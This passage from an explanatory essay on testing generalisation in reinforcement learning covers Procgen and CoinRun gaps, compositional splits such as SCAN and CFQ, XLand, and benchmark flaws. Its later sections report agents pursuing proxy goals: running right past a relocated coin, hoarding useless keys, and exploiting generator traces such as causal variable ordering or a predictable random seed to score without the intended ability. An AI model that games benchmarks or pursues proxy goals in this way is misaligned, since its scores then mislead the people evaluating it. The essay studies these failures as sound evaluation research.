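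Part of the reason is that PPO trains the network to predict future reward as well as choose actions, and some levels give more reward than others. Knowing which level it is in makes the network's predictions more accurate, so training encourages it to recognise levels even when this doesn't help it choose actions. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using a separate network for each task. The network that chose actions held 20% less information about the level than a shared network did, and the one that predicted reward held 35% more.

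They also state an upper limit on the gap, following earlier work in *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020):

gap ≤ √(2D² × I(Z; L) ÷ |L|)

|L| is the number of training levels, and D is a constant such that expected returns always lie between −D/2 and D/2. The formula captures two sensible ideas, that the gap should shrink when there are more levels and when the network knows less about which one it is in. But it works better as a guide than as a guarantee. With 8,000 levels and a return of 1 for success, the right-hand side can't exceed about 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. In RandomMazes, Cobbe and colleagues measured a gap of 15 points with 8,000 levels.

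Recognising a level also doesn't always mean relying on memory. In Maze, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time under every training method compared. The screen shows the whole maze, every maze is different, and an agent needs the layout to solve it, so a good planner's representation would also identify the level. In BigFish, the background often identifies the level but is irrelevant to eating smaller fish. Better choices of training levels in that game cut the classifier's accuracy from 80% to under 20%, and test scores improved. The measure is most useful in games like BigFish, where the agent doesn't need the details that identify a level.

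### Levels from other sources

All the tests so far drew their new levels from the generator that supplied the training levels. Justesen and colleagues also tested agents on levels designed by people. They studied the main components of these levels, wrote generators for four games, and estimated that each generator could produce between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ levels, depending on the difficulty setting. They trained some agents at a fixed difficulty and others on levels that became slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss.

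The results varied greatly from game to game:

- In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and a river, agents trained with rising difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels. They won none of the five human-designed levels.
- In Zelda, the best agents got 66% of the maximum score on the hardest generated levels and between 11% and 47% on the human-designed ones.
- In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging fire, an agent got 63% of the maximum on generated levels and between 45% and 76% on human-designed ones. This agent came from a single training run, so the result needs more caution.
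- In Boulderdash, agents did poorly on both kinds.

Training on a generator with up to 10²⁴ possible levels thus failed to prepare agents for five human-designed levels of the same game, while training on another generator prepared an agent well. To find out why, Justesen and colleagues plotted 1,000 generated levels per game on a map that placed levels with similar tile layouts close together. One of the human-designed Frogs levels was far from the rest because its starting row contains a river, which the generator never produces there. The other four were near a cluster of generated levels, but the agents lost those too, and the researchers could not explain why. All the human-designed Boulderdash levels were far from the generated ones, yet agents trained at the highest difficulty scored about as many points on them. Layout similarity was therefore a poor guide to whether the agents' skill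 would carry over.

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, made a more systematic comparison with a simulated wheeled robot that senses obstacles by laser. They used four map generators. The sparse generator scatters obstacles over open ground, the maze generator builds right-angled corridors, and the graph generator creates passages that meet at irregular angles. The fourth, called WFC after the Wave Function Collapse algorithm, fits tiles together by rules about which may be neighbours, and produces layouts such as warehouses and caverns. Jestel and colleagues trained one policy on each generator and a fifth on all four. Each policy had 100 million steps of training and three training runs. They tested every policy on 1,000 separate maps from each generator:

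| Trained on | Sparse maps | Mazes | Graph maps | WFC maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Maze | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Graph | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| WFC | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

The policy trained on sparse maps was almost perfect on new sparse maps, but in mazes it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall 97% of the time. The policy trained on mazes had learned to drive at a speed that suited corridors, so in open space it often overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

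The policy trained on all four generators did about as well as each specialist on the specialist's own maps, with an average success rate of 91.5%. This shows that one network can learn four kinds of map with little loss of performance. It is weaker evidence of a general navigation skill, because Jestel and colleagues did not test the policy in simulation on a held-out fifth generator.

The researchers also tried the policies on a real robot. The combined policy got through an arena with tables, traffic cones and footballs, which it had never met in training. In a physical maze it drove into the same dead end twice and failed, while a version with a memory found the way out. In a further simulated experiment, giving the robot directions along a route computed by a conventional planning program raised its success rate in mazes from 70% to 99%. The original policy could evidently avoid obstacles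 but had trouble finding a route. Tests on new sparse maps could hardly have revealed this, because driving towards the goal and steering around obstacles is nearly always enough there.

### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Procgen remains in regular use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) treats training on 200 easy levels and testing on unseen ones as the standard protocol. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses the same split on some of the games, but trains its agents inside a learned simulation of them. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses all 16 games and 200 levels, though its main learning curves show returns on the training levels. Because the papers differ in games, data and measures, their scores don't form a single ranking.

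An earlier comparison in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) lists test scores after training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. In BigFish, where the maximum score is 40, the best methods reached 18.5 and plain PPO reached 2.9. In Ninja, where the maximum is 10, the best methods reached 7.2 and PPO reached 6.1. Generalisation from 200 levels had clearly improved in some games, but even the best methods were well below the maximum in both BigFish and Ninja.

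Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, questions whether researchers have interpreted their scores correctly. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight ProcGen games and measured the score of an agent acting at random on the same levels. Most runs lasted only 8 million steps, so the trained agents were weaker than usual.

The most striking result comes from Heist, the Procgen game most like the key-and-door grid, in which the player collects coloured keys to open locks in a maze. After 25 million steps, the agents solved about 69% of the training levels and about 30% of the held-out ones, where random play solved about 32%. The agents had become much better at the levels they practised on, with no measurable benefit on new ones. Keshari also compared two network designs on Heist and found a statistically significant difference in their gaps between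 training and held-out performance, even though both were close to chance on held-out levels. A researcher who looked only at the gaps might have concluded that one design generalised better.

How the agent picks its actions also affects the result. A policy assigns a probability to each action, and the tester can either sample an action according to those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels when sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari examined the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested PPO or similar agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions, though in nine the test code made no explicit choice. He does not claim that any published number is wrong, but a paper that doesn't state the method leaves out a choice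 that can turn a good score into one worse than random play.

### What a gap of zero establishes

The CoinRun agents trained on 16,000 levels did almost as well on new levels, so they must have learned something that applies to CoinRun levels in general. That is a real achievement, and the agents trained on fixed sequences show that an agent can easily score well without learning anything so general.

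The gap has to be read alongside the score, however. In Keshari's shorter runs, CoinRun agents had a gap of just 0.02 points out of 10, but they solved about 57% of new levels, compared with 33% for random play and about half for Procgen's blind agents. Making training worse can also shrink the gap. In the study of level sampling, the method that directly minimised mutual information produced the smallest gap, but the damage to training performance outweighed the benefit.

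When training levels are unlimited, an agent will almost automatically show no gap between its training and test scores. CoinRun's ninth agent met about two million different levels and practically never saw one twice, so its training score was already a score on new levels. The gap therefore provides almost no information about whether such an agent generalises, and any argument that it does has to rest on the score itself.

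An excellent score on held-out levels, even one that matches the training score, does not establish what the agent has learned. CoinRun agents that did well on held-out levels ignored the coin when researchers later moved it. Similarly, the robot policy trained on sparse maps scored almost perfectly on held-out sparse maps but drove into the walls of a maze, even though its generator had produced new maps throughout training.

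## How can a test hold back combinations rather than random seeds?

The robot policy trained on sparse maps did well on 1,000 new sparse maps because they varied only in the ways the training maps did. To find out how an agent copes with a particular kind of change, a tester has to keep that change out of training and then introduce it in the test. A tester can't do this by choosing random seeds. This is the main objection that Kirk, Zhang and colleagues make to tests built entirely on seeds in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023, journal version).

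### Three ways to split the seeds

Their argument starts from the claim that generalisation is a family of problems. An agent may cope with new colours but not with new physics, and a method that improves one kind of generalisation may harm another. Researchers therefore need to say which kind they are studying and use a test that can isolate it.

Seeds can't isolate anything because they have no order or meaning. The level from seed 13 is no more like the level from seed 12 than any other, and the number doesn't reveal whether the level contains ice or a locked door. A tester can decide how many seeds to train on but not what the levels have in common. There is no real choice of test set either, since a random sample of seeds only estimates the agent's average over all of them. Kirk and colleagues conclude that this leaves three protocols:

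- Train on one seed and test on the full range. They found no purely seed-based environment where researchers do this, probably because it is too hard.
- Train on a small set of seeds and test on the full range, as with Procgen's 200 levels.
- Train on the full range except for a few seeds kept for the test. This is common with MiniGrid and with the NetHack Learning Environment, which uses a dungeon game.

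An agent can overfit to a small set, so that protocol measures how much the agent learns from few levels. But when training covers nearly every level, a held-out level usually has near-copies in the training set. For example, a tester might hold back 100 random boards from the grid with 46,080. Each board has 11 others that differ from it only in wall texture, and for about 98% of the held-out boards, all 11 are in the training set. A robot that had memorised one list of moves for each of the 60 pairings of layout and plan would pass, even though it would fail as soon as the key moved to a new square. The test would detect memorisation only if the robot had memorised each board as a complete picture.

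The objection is more about what the tester can control than how the levels are made. A researcher could generate a million levels, label each with its features and split them by label. Kirk and colleagues accept that this is possible but point out that labelling the levels, or finding the relevant settings in the generator's code, takes a lot of work. Making a generator produce a chosen value is often harder still. Someone writing a new generator can avoid much of this work by having it record every choice it makes.

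### Friction and gravity

The alternative is a generator with a separate control for each factor of variation. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, the researcher can set the friction and the strength of gravity in a simulated world. In each training world, either friction or gravity is between 0.5 and 1, and the other is fixed at 1. Plotted with one factor on each axis, the training worlds form two lines that meet at a corner.

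The tester can then choose how far to depart from those lines. Interpolation uses settings that lie on them. Combinatorial interpolation pairs a friction value with a gravity value that the agent has met separately but never together. Extrapolation uses at least one value from outside the range seen in training. The table gives the example settings from the survey and adds the product of friction and gravity, which determines how quickly level ground slows a sliding object:

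| Kind of test | Friction | Gravity | Friction × gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interpolation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Combinatorial interpolation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Combinatorial interpolation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Extrapolation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Extrapolation | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.65 |

In training, the product was always between 0.5 and 1. With both settings at 0.5 it is 0.25, so an object slides twice as far as it would in the most slippery training world. The agent has encountered both values in training, but not their combined effect. With both settings at 0.8, the product is 0.64, which is well within the training range. Both tests count as combinatorial interpolation, so to judge how demanding a test is, the tester also has to know how the factors interact.

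The survey defines combinatorial interpolation in two slightly inconsistent ways: as new pairings of familiar values, and as the convex hull of the training settings (the smallest shape without dents that contains them). In this example the hull is a triangle, and both of the survey's combinatorial settings lie outside it, so the first definition fits the examples better.

The difficulty of such a test also depends on how much the factors varied together in training. If the training worlds had formed broad bands instead of thin lines, the agent would have seen friction and gravity change at the same time and could have learned that they are independent. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered scale to be easiest, followed by new combinations of unordered values (such as colours or types of object), then values beyond the end of a scale, with entirely new unordered values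 hardest. They see no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to handle values absent from its training, unless the agent has prior knowledge or can adapt during the test.

### Control and generation together

Kirk and colleagues recommend combining random generation with settings that the researcher controls. A few settings for friction, gravity and colour produce little variety in where things are, and random generation is often the only good way to get many different layouts. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, the program generates the floor plans while the researcher controls the visual features and, to some extent, the complexity of the layout. MiniHack, a set of tools based on NetHack, lets the researcher specify a whole environment in a description language and randomise any part of it.

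Researchers may not use the controls even when an environment provides them. Kirk and colleagues also list MiniHack among the environments where researchers commonly train on all seeds but a few.

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) is a survival game that allows finer control. The player gains energy by eating and loses it through falls and predator attacks, and the reward at each step is the change in energy. All 20 tasks have the same reward, controls and physics, and differ only in their worlds. For the climbing task, the generator puts food where the player can't reach it without climbing. For the jumping task, it creates a chasm that the player can cross at only one point. Researchers can separately set the height of cliffs, the number of predators, the size and colour of objects and many other features.

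Sixteen of the tasks each need one basic skill. The other four need several skills in sequence, which the program can arrange by placing one ring of obstacles inside another. A researcher can therefore train an agent on single skills and test it on combinations. Albrecht and colleagues did this with three learning algorithms, scoring the agents on a scale where 0 is a random player and 1 is the average human. The agent trained longest, for 500 million steps, scored 0.274 on the basic tasks and 0.042 on the combined ones.

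Withholding the combinations doesn't explain the drop, because Albrecht and colleagues also trained agents on all 20 tasks, and those agents did no better on the combined tasks even though they had practised them. The low score probably reflects weak basic skills rather than a failure to combine them. A player who gets past a single obstacle 27% of the time will get past two in a row about 7% of the time and three about 2% of the time. The scores aren't exactly success rates, but 0.042 is about what chaining unreliable skills would produce. Without a comparison agent that has trained on the withheld combinations, a tester can't tell whether a low score is due to novelty or to difficulty.

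### "Jump" and "turn left"

Some of the clearest examples of this kind of split come from language, because a grammar defines exactly what the parts are. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, which a neural network has to translate into sequences of basic actions. For example, "jump left twice" becomes "turn left, jump, turn left, jump". A person who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice" without having seen it.

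Lake and Baroni trained many versions of recurrent networks, the dominant translation models of the time, and tried several ways of splitting the commands:

| Test commands | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
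| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The random split remained easy even with little training data. A network trained on about 4% of the commands got about 93% of new ones right, and with only 2% for training, accuracy was about 54%. Even the 2% training set contained every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", an average of eight times each. The random split therefore mainly tested new pairings of whole phrases that had appeared in training.

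The split by length tests extrapolation. Networks failed it partly because they ended their output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The last two rows show how much the details of a split can matter. Both tests withhold all the combinations of one command, but accuracy is 90.3% for "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump". Lake and Baroni explain the difference by what else was in the training set. The action of turning left occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of evidence about how to use it. The action of jumping occurred only in response to the single word "jump". When they added eight combined "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The network needed many examples to learn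 to combine "jump" with other words, which a person could do from the rule alone.

Even the successful result with "turn left" included odd errors. One typical network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". These errors suggest that the network was not close to mastering the rule, which a score of 90% alone would not show.

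*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) notes that the same network can do well on one SCAN split and badly on another, and that there is no principled way to decide which split matters most. Lake and Baroni themselves conceded that the "jump" test may be unfair to a network, because the bare command gives it no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking.

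*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addressed that concern by withholding combinations of familiar words from training. For instance, the network might have seen "jump", "around" and "right" in many commands, but never "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which reviews these experiments, the networks generalised considerably more systematically in this fairer test, but still did not learn the rules of composition.

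### Familiar parts, unfamiliar compounds

The dispute over "jump" suggests two requirements for a good split. The parts should be about equally common in training and testing, so that a network doesn't fail merely because it rarely saw a word in training. The combinations should differ as much as possible. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turned these requirements into a method for splitting any dataset whose generator records the rules it applied.

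"Measuring Compositional Generalization" calls the individual rules atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. If the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test set could be "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Each verb and each form of question appears once in each set, but the test set pairs each verb with the other form of question.

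To measure how much two sets differ, let p_k be the share of atom or compound k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

where the sum runs over all the atoms or all the compounds. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. In the film example, the verbs and question forms have a divergence of 0, while the pairings of verb and question form have a divergence of 1.

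The exponent α determines how much frequency affects the divergence. Keysers and colleagues use 0.5 for atoms, which treats the training and test sets alike. They use 0.1 for compounds, because whether a compound occurred in training at all matters more than how often. Suppose the whole test set consists of one compound that makes up 1% of the training set. The divergence would be 0.9 with α at 0.5, but only about 0.37 with α at 0.1. With either value, it would reach 1 only if the compound never appeared in training.

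Keysers and colleagues applied the method to a new dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It contains 239,357 generated questions, mostly about films, people and companies, and a network has to turn each one into a database query. The generator has 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. Their algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to each in turn. At every step it picks the question that brings the two divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. For the hardest splits, it maximises compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02.

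The resulting splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with 0 for a random split. Some splits that look much stricter than a random one also had a divergence close to 0. For example, Keysers and colleagues grouped questions by pattern, ignoring the particular names and properties in them, and kept whole patterns out of training. Every test question then had a pattern new to the network, but compound divergence was only 0.005 because the new patterns consisted almost entirely of familiar combinations.

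They trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 CFQ questions, and ran the same comparison on SCAN:

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Between these extremes, accuracy on CFQ fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits. The maximum-divergence splits also had longer examples in the test set than in training, but the difference in length explained only 11% to 22% of the variation. The most common mistake was leaving out part of the question. For example, when the question was which spouse of a film producer "executive produced and edited" certain films,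 the best network's output left out "executive produced".

Lake and Baroni anticipated the objection that the SCAN result is unsurprising because every statistical method does badly when the test data differ from the training data. They answered that people routinely handle such differences once they know the rule, and that the training commands contained enough evidence to learn it. The answer is stronger for CFQ, because each rule is about as common in the training data as in the test data.

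These older scores come from small networks that learned the task from the training examples alone. *-CFQ* (2020) describes follow-up work in which accuracy still fell as compound divergence rose for T5, a language model pre-trained on general text. Current language models are far larger and have read much of the public web, where phrases like "jump twice" are common and SCAN itself has long been available. Splitting the dataset can therefore no longer ensure that a combination is new to such a model. A high score would not prove that the model had recombined the parts, and the old low scores are weak evidence of how it would perform.

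### Combinations on the grid

The tester can use the same method on the key-and-door grid, with layouts and plans as the atoms. For each of the 20 layouts, the tester keeps one of the three plans out of training, so that each plan is missing from six or seven layouts. The robot trains on 30,720 boards, which include every layout and every plan. The other 15,360 boards contain only pairings of layout and plan that it has never seen. Atom divergence is well below 0.02, and the divergence of the pairings is 1, the maximum.

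This split would detect a robot that recognises a layout and recalls the plan that went with it, but not one that follows the fixed routine of moving any ball, fetching the key and opening the door, because that routine works on every pairing. A high compound divergence shows that the combinations are new, but the old solution may still work on them.

A better split would withhold a combination of steps. Some training boards could have a locked door and no ball, and others a ball in an open doorway. The test boards would have a ball in front of a locked door. A robot that can carry only one object would have to work out that it must put the ball down before picking up the key, which it never had to do in training. A robot that had learned separate routines for locked doors and for balls would probably get stuck.

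### XLand's unseen games

DeepMind has used new combinations on a far larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional world of ramps and platforms. A program generates the terrain and places cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Players can carry these objects, and each player has a gadget that either freezes an object or temporarily removes an object or another player.

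The program also builds the goals from about 200 predicates, which are statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding a yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". A goal can offer up to three alternatives, each requiring several predicates to be true together, and a player earns reward whenever its goal is met. Hide and seek needs one predicate per player, because the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's goal is not to be seen. In a simple version of Capture the Flag, one player's goal is to have the black cube on the blue floor and not on the red floor, and the other player's goal is the reverse. Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals with three alternatives of three predicates each allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

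Stooke and colleagues trained an agent on 700,000 games, none of which was Capture the Flag. The agent still did well at Capture the Flag, hide and seek, and tag, and it earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve. They describe some of these games as far outside the training distribution.

The held-out games needed no new controls, physics or predicates. The agent receives its goal as input, and it had practised with goals in the same notation. Even small groups of predicates were probably familiar. If 700,000 full-size two-player games drew their predicates evenly, each of the 19,900 possible pairs would appear together in an alternative more than 600 times, and each of the 1.3 million possible groups of three about three times. The real training games drew predicates less evenly, because the system kept choosing tasks to suit the agent's progress. But there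 were so many games and so few parts that most of what makes up a held-out game had probably occurred in training.

Familiar predicates can still require unfamiliar behaviour. Stooke and colleagues give the example of a player who has to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open space, the player only has to walk to the nearer one. In other settings, the player may have to remember a hidden route or deal with an opponent who removes them from the game on sight. Capture the Flag similarly requires a player to fetch a cube while someone else tries to take it back, so success there could reflect a new strategy.

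Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally applicable, rather than the best for any one task. For example, the agent uses its gadget on any player holding an object that matters to its own goal, whatever the other player is trying to do. This would earn reward in Capture the Flag even without a strategy specific to that game. Stooke and colleagues also found that a further 100 million steps of training on a new task could improve drastically on the agent's first attempts.

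### Changing the rules in XLand

In the original XLand, the goals changed but the way objects behaved did not. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduces a second version with what DeepMind calls production rules. Each rule has a condition and a result. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. A task can hide some or all of its rules, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several tries at each task and keeps its memory between them.

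DeepMind trained its new agent, AdA, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, made by pairing 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. It tested AdA on 1,000 more tasks from the same distribution and on 58 that people had written, after checking that none of them was in the training set. However, a task could pass this check even if AdA had trained on its world and its game separately. The hand-written tasks are more informative because their designers deliberately covered many kinds of adaptation.

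Given more tries, AdA improved on over 80% of the generated single-player tasks. On the 30 hand-written single-player tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. This is good evidence that AdA can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, provided they have the same form as those in training.

Human players solved a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, called Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes as extremely rare in XLand. The failure resembles the one with "jump", where the network had too few examples of the word in combination with others. One task can't establish the cause, but it shows why the size of a task space is a poor guide to its coverage. XLand can generate tasks like Spacer Tool, but an agent could train on billions of tasks and hardly ever encounter one.

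### When a random split is the right test

Many systems will only face familiar kinds of variation. If a robot's future boards will come from the same generator as its training boards, a random sample of held-out boards gives an unbiased estimate of how well it will do. A split that withholds combinations would underestimate its performance. Likewise, if people ask a CFQ network the same mixture of questions as in its training set, the relevant accuracy is the 98% from the random split, not the 18% from the split that withholds combinations.

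Kirk and colleagues criticise training on all seeds but a few, yet they think it should be the standard protocol throughout reinforcement learning, because it matches more real uses than testing an agent on the same instances it trained on. Lake and Baroni call the success of their networks on the random split an important positive result. Most sentences in a large body of text occur only once, so a translation system that handles new mixtures of familiar phrases is already useful.

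The argument for a random split depends on knowing that future situations will resemble the training set, which is easier to guarantee for a generator than for the real world. A random split also weights each situation by how often it occurs. If a dangerous combination makes up one test case in 10,000, an agent can fail on it every time and still score 99.99%.

Both problems can arise with self-driving cars. Kirk and colleagues point out that a car may be able to train only in certain cities or weather but will have to drive safely in others. Suppose its developers have recorded sunny and rainy drives in one city but only sunny drives in another. They could keep the sunny drives in the first city out of training and use them to test whether the car can combine a familiar city with familiar weather. A random split of the same recordings would put every recorded pairing of city and weather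 into both the training and test sets, and the test score would not measure how well the car drives in rain in the second city.

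## How do agents exploit what all generated instances have in common?

The robot that always walked to the bottom right corner got a perfect score on held-out boards because the generator always put the goal there. A generator regularity is a pattern like this one that the generator's design produces in every instance, whether or not it belongs to the intended task.

Suppose two policies, π₁ and π₂, take the same actions on every board that the generator can produce and differ only on boards that it can't. Then

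R(π₁, C_test) = R(π₂, C_test)

for every test set C_test that comes from this generator. If π₁ heads for the green square and π₂ heads for the corner, a million more held-out boards won't tell them apart.

Generating more training levels doesn't solve this problem and can make it harder to notice, because an agent that no longer fails on new levels may still be pursuing the wrong goal.

### A coin that never moves

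The best-known example is CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 of these levels, many more than earlier CoinRun agents needed to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. They then built test levels with the coin at a random reachable spot.

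The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

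An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its raw success rate can be mistaken for partial success at seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have in that case. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a replication, made a similar comparison and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage may have come from avoiding lava and monsters, since the trained agent kept moving right past the coin.

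Several goals fit the training levels equally well, including moving right, reaching the wall and getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which one the agents had learned. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The same regularity in the training levels had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin in one agent.

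Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches a randomly placed one about 55% of the time, ignoring it lowers the training score by less than one percentage point at 2%. Even this small reduction was enough to change what the agents learned. But a held-out test with the same mixture would barely reveal whether an agent ignored the coin, because an otherwise perfect agent that did so would still score about 99%.

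The variation also doesn't have to cover every coin position. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Mazes needed more variation than that, so the amount required evidently differs from game to game. Langosco and colleagues changed Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese, so that the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they later moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Test scores improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though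 the corner itself was no longer a reliable guide to the cheese.

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. In the test, they replaced the goal with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. It had generalised by colour instead of shape. Nothing in training favoured one over the other, so whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the designer intended.

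The feature that all training instances share can also be a ratio between objects. Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, another Procgen game, so that the agent collects keys, uses each one to open a chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that show what the player is carrying. The test levels contained no new objects or rules, yet the agent's average reward was much lower.

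### Traces of the generator in the data

A program that generates test environments can also leave patterns in them that have nothing to do with the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from causal discovery, where an agent gets a table of data and has to work out which variables cause which. The program that generated the data listed the variables in causal order, with every cause before its effects.

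With ten variables there are 45 pairs, and knowing the order determines which way cause and effect could run in each one. The agent was supposed to infer that direction from the data. A method that used the order scored 0.639, and 0.018 without it. New datasets from the same program would all have the same weakness, and the submitted code would look like an ordinary attempt at the task. Shao and colleagues constructed this case to test their auditing method, so it doesn't show how often agents take such shortcuts. Their audit found none in 139 ordinary runs on the collection of tasks they adapted.

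They describe a related case in which an agent could work out the seed of an environment's random number generator and then pick the best option in every round. Every instance could look different and still be predictable, because the differences were always produced in the same way.

Regularities can also occur in the inputs that a program generates to check an answer. KernelBench asks language models to write fast code for graphics processors and tests the code on random arrays of numbers. The numbers change from one check to the next, but the size of the arrays and their arrangement in memory don't. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a set of earlier solutions and found that this lack of variation had led KernelBench to overstate the share of correct code by about 31 percentage points. More random checks of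 the same kind would not have revealed the errors.

### Misleading features that a held-out test can catch

Some misleading features do differ between instances, and ordinary held-out levels can expose an agent that relies on them. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that an agent rewarded for moving forward through levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer at the top of the screen. These change as the player advances, so on a familiar level they indicate roughly where the player is. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target score of 5,000 on the 47 training levels.

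Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains of 89 and 120 points (about 8% and 11%) compare with a standard deviation of 40 points between runs. The agents improved because the scoreboard had been useful only on the training levels.

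They call this observational overfitting and describe it with a simple model. Let s be the true state of the game, such as the positions of the player and the enemies, and let θ identify the level. The agent observes

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f produces the features that work the same way in every level, g_θ produces features whose relation to the state changes from level to level, and h combines them into an image. In a simplified linear version with one training level, the agent puts a share α of its weight on the output of f and the remaining 1 − α on the output of g_θ, and its training score is the same for every α. On a new level, g_θ changes and only the policy with α = 1 still works.

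If the generator used the same g for every level, every value of α would do equally well on held-out levels too. The coin in CoinRun is such a case. In Song and colleagues' model, the features that never change are the important ones and those that change are distractions, but the far end of a CoinRun level never changes and is still not the goal.

### Scoring code that every task shares

The tasks in a test for language-model agents usually also share the software that runs them and scores the results. Many of these tests use tasks that people wrote or collected, but a flaw in the shared scoring code has the same effect as a regularity in a task generator, because adding new tasks doesn't remove it.

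Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. In seven, the tasks themselves had flaws, for example because an agent could succeed without the intended ability. Seven also had flaws in how they judged success. They measured the effect of several flaws:

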